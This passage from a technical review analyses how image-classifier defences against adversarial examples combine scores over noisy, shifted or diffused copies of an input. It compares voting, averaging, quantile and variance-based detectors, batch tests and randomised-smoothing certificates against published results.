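Most detectors compute a numerical score for each copy, and voting discards part of it. If each copy with a score above 1 counts as one vote to flag the input, scores of 1.1 and 9 have the same effect. Reporting only the verdict also discards how close the vote was. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right with probability 0.7. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits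 8 to 6. Reporting the number of votes to flag, instead of a yes or no, preserves the margin and lets the defender change the vote threshold later without running the copies again.

Choosing a voting rule means choosing which quantile of the scores to compare with the threshold. A majority vote over an odd number of copies is equivalent to using the median, since most of the scores exceed the threshold exactly when the median does. The any-copy rule uses the highest score, and requiring three flags out of 20 uses the third-highest, which is roughly the 85th percentile.

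An average uses the size of every score, so when the noise follows a bell curve, a median needs about 57% more copies to be equally precise. For the detector in the previous section with D = 3, b = 1 and w = 2, averaging 25 copies gives an error of 8.2%, and a majority vote gives about 9.0%. Both errors fall toward the same limit of 6.7% as copies are added, because a bell curve's mean and median are equal.

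Outliers can make the median more precise than the average. Suppose one score in 20 is drawn with a standard deviation of 20 instead of the usual 2. The variance of an average of n scores rises from 4/n to 23.8/n. The variance of the median rises only from about 6.3/n to 6.9/n, because an extreme score affects the median no more than any other score on the same side of it. The average now needs more than three times as many copies as the median for the same precision.

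An outlier can also be evidence of manipulation. If five copies of an image score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 9.0, and the threshold is 1, the median is 0.3, so a majority vote passes the image. The average is 2.0, so averaging flags it, as does the any-copy rule. The median gives the right result if the image is clean and the 9.0 came from an unusual noise draw. But if the image is manipulated and only an occasional draw disrupts the alteration, the median discards the one score that reveals it. Majority voting fails for this reason in the example with flag rates of 2% and 30%.

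When the noise skews the scores, their mean and median approach different values as copies are added. Their error rates can then level off at different values, so the defender has to compare them on real inputs. A high quantile may detect rare reactions that the median misses, but it depends on only a few of the scores and usually takes more copies to estimate accurately.

Another advantage of votes is that they are always 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's bound applies whatever the distribution of the original scores. For an average of raw scores, the bound depends on their full range, and it gives no guarantee if they are unbounded. Randomised smoothing also uses vote counts to compute its certificates.

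### Disagreement as evidence

Differences between a model's outputs on copies of one input may show that the input is manipulated, but the rules so far treat them as noise to remove. Suppose a model gives one image a 60% probability of being a cat on every copy, and gives another image 20% on half the copies and 100% on the other half. Averaging gives 60% for both, although the model's response to the second image is much less stable.

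When each copy gives a yes-or-no result, the spread of the results adds no information to their average. If a share q of the copies is flagged, the average is q and the variance is q(1 − q). The spread is separate evidence only when the results are numerical or have more than two possible values.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used the spread as a detection score. They put the randomness in the network and left the image unchanged. Their method relies on dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are on after training. Feinman and colleagues kept dropout running and passed each image through the network 50 times. For each class, they calculated the variance of the network's output yᵢ over the T runs,

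(1/T) Σ yᵢ² − ((1/T) Σ yᵢ)²,

and averaged the result over the classes. A high value suggested a manipulated image.

More runs measure this variance more accurately but do not make it approach zero. If the outputs follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 61% of the true variance with 4 runs, 20% with 50 and 10% with 200. Because the formula divides by T, the estimate is also too low on average, by 25% with 4 runs and 2% with 50, so a defender who changes the number of runs should recalibrate the threshold. Here too, some errors remain however many runs are used, because some clean images have a higher true variance than some manipulated ones.

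On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that an attack by Carlini and Wagner raised the variance above that of the original image in 92.9% of cases. The figure was 83.4% for an attack that altered the image step by step and stopped as soon as the label changed, but only 4.0% when the same attack continued well past that point. The extra steps probably moved the image deep into the wrong class's region, where the variance is small because the network gives the same wrong answer whichever units are off.

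Feinman and colleagues used another score, which measures how close the image's internal representation is to those of training images in the predicted class. This score moved in the expected direction for 98.8% of the images that the longer attack produced. A detector using both scores reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.926 on handwritten digits and 0.855 on CIFAR-10, counting harmlessly noisy images as clean. Carlini and Wagner later showed that an attacker who knew about the defence could defeat the dropout test.

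Variance is only one measure of disagreement. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) also discusses measures based on entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly over the classes. If every run gives two classes 50% each, the entropy of the average prediction is one bit. It is also one bit if half the runs give the first class 100% and the other half give the second class 100%. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual runs, which leaves zero in the first case and one bit in the second. The paper also found that dropout misses some uncertainty, so low disagreement between dropout runs does not show that a network has seen similar images before.

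A Bayesian neural network randomises the weights themselves, drawing each one from a learned bell curve on every run. *Adv-BNN* (2018) averages 10 to 20 runs of such a network to get a steady classification, so the differences between runs are only a nuisance. The detector BATER uses the differences as evidence. Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Detection With Bayesian Neural Network*, describe how it works:

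1. It runs the same image through the network several times and collects the outputs of selected hidden layers.
2. For each layer, it combines the outputs into a histogram and compares this with a histogram from training images of the predicted class.
3. It measures the distance between the histograms, roughly how far the values in one would have to move to match the other.
4. A simple classifier uses the distances from all the selected layers to decide whether to flag the image.

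Li and colleagues call this distance "dispersion", but it is not the variance between runs. A histogram can be far from the usual one because its centre has moved, even if its width is normal. More runs add values to the histogram and make the distance more accurate. In a test on handwritten digits, four runs worked better than one, but adding many more helped little, possibly because each run already provides a whole layer of values.

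*Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, compares BATER with the same method applied to an ordinary network. Against a standard iterative attack on CIFAR-10, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 across the ten classes with the Bayesian network, and from 0.410 to 0.729 with the ordinary one. But the Bayesian network used four runs and the ordinary one used a single run, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from repetition. The paper also gives a proof that random weights increase the difference between clean and manipulated images. The experiments are better evidence than the proof, which subtracts the same random output from both sides of a distance, a step that is valid only for a constant.

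The 2021 version also reports that manipulated images from this attack produced hidden outputs with larger standard deviations than clean images. The researchers then designed a defence-aware attack to reduce those standard deviations by keeping the scores of different classes close together. On CIFAR-10, this attack lowered the area under the curve only from 0.971 to 0.893, but it lowered the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 81.3% to 0.2%.

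## Image detectors that average over noise

Published image detectors differ in what they measure on each noisy copy and how they combine the measurements. The main designs use the change in the class scores, the drop in the model's confidence, or the output of a second model trained on ordinary pictures. Recent work also averages over shifted copies of an image and over whole batches of images. The results below are for attackers unaware of the detector, except where a sentence mentions defence-aware attackers.

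### Changes in the class scores

The noise test of Roth and colleagues measures how noise changes the gap between two class scores. In a standard classifier, this gap is the logarithm of the odds of one class against the other. Log-odds can reveal changes that barely affect the model's confidence. If a network is almost certain that a picture shows a cat, noise might raise the probability of "dog" from 0.001% to 0.01%. The probability of "cat" hardly moves, but the log-odds shift by 2.3.

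The test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original image and record the gap between the predicted class and every other class.
2. Run it on a noisy copy and calculate how far each gap has moved in favour of the other class.
3. Standardise each change by subtracting the average change for clean training images of the predicted class and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many copies and average the results for each pair of classes.
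5. Compare each average with a threshold for that pair of classes, and flag the image if any average reaches its threshold.

Standardising is necessary because a network confuses some classes more easily than others. Suppose noise moves clean cat pictures towards "dog" by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and towards "truck" by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A move of 0.9 towards "truck" is then much more suspicious than a move of 1.5 towards "dog", because the first is four standard deviations above its average and the second is only one.

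With ten classes, each image has nine averages, and any one of them can trigger a false alarm. If 1% of clean images reached each threshold and the nine comparisons were independent, the test would flag 8.6% of clean images. Roth and colleagues therefore set the thresholds so that the false positive rate of the whole test stays below a chosen limit, usually 1%.

Averaging each class's changes across the copies before taking the largest also helps the detector separate manipulated images from clean ones. Suppose the nine changes on a single copy are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that noise favours no class if the image is clean. Averaging each class's changes separately then brings all nine close to zero. If the detector instead took the largest change on each copy and averaged those, the result for a clean image would stay near 1.5 however many copies it used, because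 one of the nine is usually high by chance. For a manipulated image whose original class gains 2 on average, averaging first gives 2.0 and taking the largest first gives about 2.2. The gap between the two images is therefore 2 when the detector averages first, but only about 0.75 when it takes the largest first.

Roth and colleagues tested each image with uniform, Bernoulli and normal noise at several strengths, using 256 noisy copies for each combination of type and strength. They reached a verdict for each combination and took the majority. Because each verdict is based on 256 copies, little randomness is left for this vote to remove, as a vote over copies would. It mainly combines different measurements of the same image.

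Performance did not drop much when the test used fewer copies and only the best combination of noise type and strength, which made it about ten times faster. This fits the variance formula. If the noise in one copy had twice the standard deviation of the differences among images, it would make up 1.5% of the variance after averaging 256 copies and 13% after averaging 26. But the paper gives no detection rate for a single copy, so readers can't tell how much of the performance comes from averaging.

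The main tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps to increase the classifier's error while keeping each pixel's change within a limit. The limits were 8/255 of the pixel range on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, the smallest at which almost every attack succeeded.

| Dataset | Network | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
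| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The detection rates are all high, but the false positive rates differ almost tenfold, and two of them exceed the 1% target. Thresholds chosen on one set of images evidently do not carry over exactly to another. The difference in false positive rates matters most when attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, 4.7% of the inputs flagged with the WideResNet would be attacks, compared with only 0.5% with Inception V3.

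Increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 1,000 made almost no difference to detection on CIFAR-10, but changing the type of attack did. With the 7-layer network, the test detected 91.6% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method at a false positive rate of 4.8%. Roth and colleagues had calibrated the test on PGD attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and they suggest that calibrating on attacks that limit the total change would improve this result.

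The test can also suggest an attacked image's original class, which is usually the one whose average exceeds its threshold by the most. Roth and colleagues improved on this rule by training a simple classifier on all the averages. With the WideResNet, the defence raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. Adding noise alone could not correct the labels this well, because the wrong class usually still scored highest.

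### Drops in confidence

In 2019, Huang, Wang and Wang, in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, proposed a test that needs only the classifier's confidence in its chosen class. If F(x) is the probability that the classifier gives this class for the image x, and η is the noise, the relative drop in confidence is

r = (F(x) − F(x + η)) / F(x).

A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives r = 1/3. If the noise increases the confidence, r is negative.

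Huang and colleagues calculate r for 50 noisy copies and summarise the results with 17 quantiles, from 10% to 90% in steps of five percentage points. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, converts these 17 numbers into a confidence that the image is manipulated. They train it on clean images and images from a known attack.

Quantiles preserve differences that averaging removes. Suppose confidence drops by 10% on every copy of one image, but drops by 50% on a fifth of the copies of another image and not at all on the rest. The average drop is 10% for both images. The 90% quantile is 10% for the first and 50% for the second, so the support vector machine can distinguish them.

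With 50 copies, the measured 90% quantile typically falls between the true 86% and 94% quantiles. The summary also leaves out the most extreme tenth of results at each end, so a reaction that appears on only one or two of the 50 copies barely affects it.

#### How large an alteration can 50 copies reveal?

Huang and colleagues derive a formula that relates the number of copies, the size of the noise and the largest alteration that the test should detect. Here δ is the straight-line distance between the manipulated image and the original, with each pixel value as one dimension, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value. They assume that the boundary between the wrong class and the right one is flat, passes through the original image, and is perpendicular to the alteration.

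A noisy copy then returns to the right class if the noise moves it by at least δ in one particular direction. Along any single direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. One copy therefore crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−δ/σ), and at least one of m copies crosses with probability

1 − (1 − Φ(−δ/σ))ᵐ.

If each copy has a chance of 1/m of crossing, this comes to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Huang and colleagues take this as the limit of detection. Setting Φ(−δ/σ) equal to 1/m gives the largest detectable alteration:

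δ_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/m).

For their CIFAR-10 setting of σ = 0.05, the formula gives these limits:

| Copies | δ_max / σ | Largest detectable alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.064 |
| 50 | 2.05 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 0.116 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.186 |

Extra copies raise the limit very slowly. Going from 50 copies to 10,000 increases it by about 80%. Increasing the noise by 80% would have the same effect with no extra copies, but would disturb clean images more.

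The perpendicular boundary is the worst case among flat boundaries through the original image, because a tilted one is closer to the manipulated image and so easier to cross. The limit is still too optimistic in one respect, since it requires only one crossing in 50 copies, and the quantiles discard a single extreme result. About a tenth of the copies must cross to affect the 90% quantile, which lowers the limit at σ = 0.05 from 0.103 to 0.064.

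In other respects the limit is too pessimistic. Confidence can drop well before a copy crosses the boundary, and many attacks stop just inside the wrong class, so the boundary is much closer to the altered image than the original is. The test detected 98.7% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate, although the attacks' average alteration was 0.29. If the boundary passed through the original image and σ were 0.05, the test would need about 300 million copies to reveal an alteration of that size.

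When Huang and colleagues increased the size of the alterations on CIFAR-10, detection began to decline at about 0.1, which they regard as confirming the formula. But the formula's errors are in opposite directions, so the close agreement could be partly luck. It is safer to use the formula as a rough guide to choosing σ than to treat it as a guarantee.

#### Training the classifier to ignore noise

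Huang and colleagues retrained the classifier on noisy images, which raised the share of Carlini and Wagner's attacks that the detector caught on CIFAR-10 from 77.1% to 98.7%. Retraining makes the classifier's output on clean images less sensitive to noise, so the long-run averages for clean and manipulated images are further apart, an effect that using more copies cannot produce. It also reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy by about one to three percentage points.

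Even without retraining, the detector did fairly well across three attacks, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.986 to 0.998 on handwritten digits, 0.928 to 0.984 on CIFAR-10, and 0.869 to 0.919 on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues also tested feature squeezing, which applies a fixed transformation, such as reducing the number of colours, and checks whether the model's output changes. Feature squeezing did about as well on digits, but scored between 0.461 and 0.898 on ImageNet. This suggests that noise is the better probe, but it doesn't measure the benefit of averaging, because the two detectors alter the image in different ways. All the results for the noise detector use the full set of 50 copies.

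The detector also worked on some attacks it wasn't trained on. When Huang and colleagues trained it on a simpler iterative attack, it caught 95% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks on CIFAR-10.

#### A noise test with a single draw

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, use noise for one of their two criteria. They run the classifier on the original image and on a copy with normal noise, and add up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities:

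Δ = Σ |p_k(x) − p_k(x + η)|, summed over the classes k.

If "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "dog" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, Δ is 0.6. A large Δ counts as evidence of manipulation. The definition uses a single noisy copy, without averaging.

For the other criterion, the detector runs an attack on the image it receives and counts the steps needed to change the label. Random noise rarely pushes a clean image across a class boundary, but an attack can usually find a direction in which some boundary is close, so an image that takes many steps is suspicious. The detector counts steps towards a chosen class and steps towards any other class, and flags the image if either count or Δ exceeds its threshold.

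On ImageNet, when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, the combined detector caught 97.6% of PGD attacks and 98.1% of Carlini and Wagner attacks at a 5% false positive rate. When the limit was 0.1, those rates fell to 89.6% and 57.0%. Yu and colleagues say that Δ alone perfectly separates clean images from those made by an attacker unaware of the detector. Their plot shows only the middle 40% of the values in each group, which is too little to support that claim. The 57.0% result also shows that some of these attacks passed all the detector's criteria.

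They acknowledge that the false positive rate remains high and attribute this to the large variance of the measurements. Averaging Δ over more copies would reduce only the part of its variance that comes from noise, and it wouldn't reduce the variance of the step counts, which don't depend on the noise. On ImageNet, the noise criterion took 0.07 seconds for a clean image and the slower of the two step counts took 4.5 seconds, so even 50 separate repetitions of the noise criterion would take less time than that count.

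A defender who averages this measurement can average either the distances or the model's outputs. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.8 for the original image, 0.9 for one noisy copy and 0.7 for another, and "dog" has the remaining probability each time. Δ is 0.2 for both copies, so the average distance is 0.2. Averaging the outputs first gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, the same as for the original, so the distance is zero. The average distance measures how unstable the output is, while the distance from the original output to the average output measures whether noise moves it consistently in one direction. Roth and colleagues average positive and negative changes, which can cancel, so they measure this consistent movement.

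### Averaging over noise levels

All the detectors above depend on how the protected classifier responds to noise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, use a diffusion model instead. A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by removing noise in small steps. Given a noisy picture and its noise level, it estimates how to change each pixel value to make the picture more like the training data.

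Researchers call this estimate the score. It is a vector with one number for every pixel value, unlike a detection score, which is a single number. Formally, the score is the gradient ∇ log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of the training pictures with noise of level t added.

A picture that has moved away from the training data should have a longer score vector. Zhang and colleagues checked this on clean and manipulated ImageNet pictures. At any one noise level, most manipulated pictures had longer vectors than clean ones, but the two groups overlapped considerably, and the lengths depended on the level. They concluded that a score at one level was too unreliable and averaged over many:

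S(x) = the average of ∇ log p_t(x) over noise levels t from 0 to T.

The Expected Perturbation Score is the average of the vectors a diffusion model produces from noisy copies of an image, with one copy at each noise level. It uses the lowest 20 of the 1,000 levels for CIFAR-10 and the lowest 50 for ImageNet.

The long-run averages depend on the size of the noise, so averaging over several noise levels can raise or lower the error floor, while repeated draws at one level cannot.

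#### Why average over levels?

Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which clean data follow a bell curve and the variance v of the noisy data increases with the noise level. An alteration of size ε shifts the score by ε/v, and the score's standard deviation among clean images is 1/√v. The shift is therefore ε/√v standard deviations, which is largest at the lowest noise level, so that level separates clean from manipulated images best.

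For the average over levels, their formulas give a shift of ε times the mean of 1/v, and a variance equal to the mean of 1/v. The ratio of the shift to the standard deviation is therefore ε times the square root of that mean. Suppose v is 1 at one level and 4 at another. The ratio is ε at the first level and 0.5ε at the second. Averaging the two gives 0.79ε, which is better than using the second level alone but worse than using the first.

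The theory explains why averaging over noise levels protects against choosing a poor one, but not why it should outperform the best single level. It might do so in practice, because the diffusion model only estimates the score and its errors may differ between levels, but this has to be tested in the experiments.

#### From the average to a verdict

The simplest way to use S(x) is to flag the image if the vector is too long, but this ignores the vector's direction. Zhang and colleagues' full detector uses a trained measure of similarity to compare the whole vector with the averaged vectors of a set of clean images. They trained this measure on clean images and on images from one-step attacks. Their formula, called the maximum mean discrepancy, has three terms, but two are usually the same for every image tested, so the result depends on the average similarity between the image's vector and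 those of the clean images.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve on ImageNet for a single score, the average, and the full detector. Attacks marked ℓ₂ limit the total change to the image, and the others limit the change to each pixel. FGSM is the one-step attack from the panda example, BIM is an iterative version of it, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

| Attack | Length of a single score | Length of the averaged score | Full detector |
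|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.721 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack | 0.915 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| FGSM, ℓ₂ | 0.883 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| BIM, ℓ₂ | 0.676 | 0.717 | 1.000 |

The averaged score is better in six of the seven rows, and much better in several, but it is worse for the one-step ℓ₂ attack. The improvements may not all come from averaging. Zhang and colleagues computed the single score by running the diffusion model on the original image without adding noise, so the averaged score differs both in adding noise and in averaging over 50 levels.

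Another experiment partly separates these changes. Zhang and colleagues ran the full detector on smaller alterations, up to 1/255 per pixel, with and without adding noise to the images. Noise raised the area under the curve by an average of 0.019 over 12 attacks. The largest gain was for the ℓ₂ version of BIM, from 0.944 to 0.993. For PGD, the area rose from 0.927 to 0.964, which cut the gap to a perfect score by about half. These gains are useful, but the detector was already good without random noise.

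The diffusion model's output matters far more than averaging. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the averaged score with the image itself but kept the comparison method, the area fell to about 0.71. For the two ℓ₂ attacks in the table, switching from length to the full comparison also helped much more than averaging did.

They also varied T, the highest noise level, from 1 to 100 on ImageNet. The detectors that used an average improved as T increased, then levelled off or declined slightly, while a single score's performance fluctuated widely with its noise level. Increasing T adds both more copies and stronger noise, so this experiment can't show which number of copies is best at a fixed noise level.

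The perfect areas in the last column come from 500 clean and 500 manipulated images, and the iterative attacks ran for only five steps. Even if a detector flags none of 500 clean images, its false positive rate could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, that is about 60 times the rate needed for half the flagged inputs to be attacks.

#### The same average in purification

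*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* uses the Expected Perturbation Score for purification rather than detection. Purification adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's alteration. Too little noise leaves the alteration in place, and too much destroys the image.

The method averages the score over noise levels up to 20 and uses the length of the resulting vector to decide how much noise to add to each image. Larger alterations tend to produce longer vectors, so the most suspicious images receive the most noise. On CIFAR-10, this raised one purifier's accuracy on clean images from 89.7% to 93.3%, because most clean images received less noise than before.

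When the researchers used the length of a single score instead, accuracy on clean images still improved, but accuracy against defence-aware attackers fell. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a single score is unreliable.

### Averaging over small shifts

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that averages over copies of an image to recover the right answer rather than to flag the image. It shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to a limit d in each direction, so the copies are not random. This gives (2d + 1)² copies, including the unshifted one. The tested limits of 1, 2 and 3 give 9, 25 and 49 copies.

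The network processes each shifted copy up to a chosen layer, where the output is still a grid of features matching positions in the image. The defence shifts the grids back into line with the original, averages them, and runs the rest of the network once on the average. The name comes from stochastic resonance, a technique that recovers fine detail from a coarse measurement by repeating the measurement with small disturbances.

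Averaging noisy images would preserve the attacker's alteration, because it is in every copy. This defence averages features instead. Shifting the image changes how the alteration lines up with the network's internal grid. The picture's own features should remain similar after the grids are realigned, while the alteration's effect changes from copy to copy.

If these effects are uncorrelated and about equal in size, averaging N copies reduces the typical effect by a factor of √N. With 49 copies, the alteration would keep only a seventh of its effect. If the effects have an average correlation of ρ, the remaining fraction is

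√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With ρ = 0.2 and 49 copies, this is 47% instead of 14%. No number of copies can bring it below 45% because, as with detection, averaging does not remove what the copies have in common.

Lao and colleagues measured how accurately a vision transformer, a common type of image network, classified attacked ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy without an attack was 72.9%.

| Copies | Alteration up to 1/255 | Up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
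|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 57.5% | 45.9% | 27.9% | 11.7% |
| 25 | 60.4% | 51.6% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
| 49 | 62.1% | 54.9% | 42.5% | 25.8% |

Without the defence, accuracy was 48.1% for the smallest alterations. Using nine copies raised it by 9.4 percentage points, and adding the next 40 raised it by only another 4.6. For the largest alterations, accuracy more than doubled between 9 copies and 49. This is clearer evidence about the number of copies than most of the detectors provide, but each increase also adds larger shifts, which may account for some of the gain.

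The stage at which the defence combines the copies also matters. On a CIFAR-10 network already trained to resist attacks, averaging the aligned features raised accuracy under PGD from 48.2% to 56.1%, while an earlier method that combines the final outputs of altered copies reached 53.0%. Averaging features was also better in Lao and colleagues' test on estimating motion between video frames, which used the same shifts for both approaches. The network's final output has lost much of the information about where features appeared in the image.

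The defence lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images only slightly, from 85.0% to 84.9%. A detector could perhaps compare the averaged prediction with the ordinary one and flag images where they differ, but Lao and colleagues did not test this.

### Testing images in batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images differs from a reference set of clean ones. Unlike a detector that judges one image at a time, this test can partly average out random differences among images, which lets it detect a small but consistent effect.

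The test uses two measurements. For the first, it runs the classifier on each image without added noise and records the features in the second-to-last layer. It then compares the spread of these features across the batch with the spread in the reference set.

For the second, it makes K noisy copies of every image and computes a covariance matrix of the same features, which describes how much each feature varies among the copies and which features vary together. The test compares the matrices from the incoming batch with those from the clean reference images. This extends the work of Feinman and colleagues, who also used disagreement as evidence but reduced it to a single average variance.

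As with that variance, more copies only make each matrix more accurate. The comparison then averages the similarity between matrices over many pairs of images. A batch test can therefore benefit from more copies or more images, but extra copies cannot make up for too few images.

The test pools the reference and incoming images, divides them at random into two new groups and recomputes the difference. It repeats this many times and sets the threshold so that only 5% of the random divisions exceed it. If the incoming batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference images, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

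Zhou and colleagues report each measurement separately, so it is unusually easy to see what the noisy copies contribute. For PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 4/255, the covariance measurement, which uses the noisy copies, detected 48.6% of batches of 10 manipulated images, 82.8% of batches of 20 and every batch of 50. The measurement without noise detected every batch, even those of 10 images, so the noisy copies could not improve detection here.

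In mixed batches of 50 images, including the noisy copies actually reduced detection:

| Clean images in the batch | Spread across the batch, no noise | Covariance over noisy copies | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 35.6% | 100% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 14.2% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 77.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| 100% (false alarms) | 6.0% | 5.6% | 3.8% |

When 10 of the 50 images in a batch were manipulated, the measurement without noise detected 77.8% of batches, but the combined test detected only 35.0%. The covariance measurement was barely more likely to flag such a batch than a clean one, so including it mostly weakened the stronger signal. It helped mainly against attackers who knew about the defence, because they found it harder to suppress than the spread across the batch.

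Batch testing suits attacks that arrive in bursts. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, only about 0.5% of batches of 50 contain any attack, and nearly all of those contain just one. With a 5% false alarm rate, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by about ten to one even if the test caught every attack. An alarm also doesn't identify which image is manipulated, so the defender needs a further check. Because the test only detects a difference between two groups of images, a harmless change in the kind of pictures users send can also set it off.

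## Majority votes with a guarantee: images, malware and prompts

The detection rates above apply to the attacks that researchers tried, and a different attack might do better. Randomised smoothing returns a classifier's most common answer over many noisy copies of an input. It can provide a certificate, which is a proof, at a stated confidence, that no alteration below a given size changes that answer, even if the alteration comes from an attack nobody has invented yet. The method aims to label a manipulated input correctly rather than detect the manipulation, but its votes can also support a detector.

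### Voting over the surrounding region

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) proposed a similar vote without a proof. They took a handwritten 0 and used Carlini and Wagner's attacks to make a network classify it as each of the other nine digits. They then made 10,000 noisy copies of each attacked image, randomly changing every pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the attacked images, the network labelled a majority of the copies 0.

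Their classifier therefore labels 1,000 random points in a region around an input and returns the most common label. A larger region reaches further past an alteration, but also includes more of the neighbouring classes. Cao and Gong enlarged the region in steps of 0.01 and kept the largest size that did not reduce accuracy on clean validation images, which was 0.3 for digits and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Because they used no attacked images, the setting is not tied to any one attack.

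Accuracy on clean images stayed at 99.4% for digits and 90.1% for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks, which always succeeded against the ordinary networks, now succeeded less than 20% of the time on digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. Roth and colleagues found that noise usually failed to restore the right label. The attacks probably explain the difference. By default, Carlini and Wagner's method looks for the smallest alteration that works, which leaves the image barely inside the wrong class, while the PGD attacks that Roth and colleagues mainly used can push it much further in.

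When Cao and Gong doubled the size of the alterations on digits, up to 64% of attacks succeeded. The vote protects against small alterations better than large ones, but Cao and Gong had no formula for how large an alteration it can withstand.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Cohen and colleagues derived such a formula by using noise that follows a bell curve. Take any classifier f, and add independent noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose:

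g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

Because g depends on exact probabilities, its answer is not random, but a computer can only estimate it from a finite number of copies. Suppose that f chooses the top class with probability at least p, and that p is above 1/2. Then g gives the same answer for every image whose straight-line distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

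If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the radius R is 0.64. For scale, an alteration of length 1 could change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered image as two overlapping clouds. The defender knows only that f gives the top class to a share p of the original's cloud. In the worst case, the region where f gives that class contains as little of the altered image's cloud as possible. How much more likely a point is in one cloud than in the other depends only on its position along the direction of the alteration. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original.

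An alteration of length δ moves the cloud towards this boundary and reduces the top class's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ).

In the example, an alteration of length 0.3 can reduce the share from 90% to no less than 75%. The share cannot fall to 50% until δ reaches R, so a shorter alteration cannot overturn the majority. The argument assumes nothing about the network. If p is all we know about f, the formula gives the best possible guarantee, because a classifier with a flat boundary reaches the limit exactly.

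In use, the defender sees only the image that arrives and computes the radius R around it. If the original lies within R of that image, g gives both images the same label. The certificate doesn't show that the label is right or that nobody altered the image. An image altered by more than R can receive a certificate for the wrong class.

### Abstaining and detecting

To estimate g(x), Cohen and colleagues classify n noisy copies and compare the votes for the two leading classes. They calculate the probability that a lead this large would arise by chance if the two classes were equally likely. The procedure returns the leading class if this probability is at most 0.1%, and otherwise abstains. As a result, it returns a class other than g(x) at most 0.1% of the time.

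The table shows the majority needed when only two classes receive votes, and how often the procedure abstained on ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25.

| Copies | Majority needed | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 1% |

Abstaining resembles flagging an input because a manipulated image may split the vote, but an ambiguous clean photograph also splits it. With 100 copies, treating every abstention as a flag would give a false positive rate of 12%. It would also miss a manipulated image if most of the image's noisy copies received the wrong label.

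Abstentions reflect only uncertainty about which class leads, so they disappear as the defender adds copies, unless two classes are exactly tied. A detector, by contrast, keeps flagging an input whose long-run average is past the threshold.

The certificate doesn't prevent abstentions either. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, an alteration of length 0.6 is inside the radius, but it could reduce the top class's share to 53%. A vote of 100 copies would then abstain almost every time, so the attacker could keep the system from answering, though not force a wrong answer.

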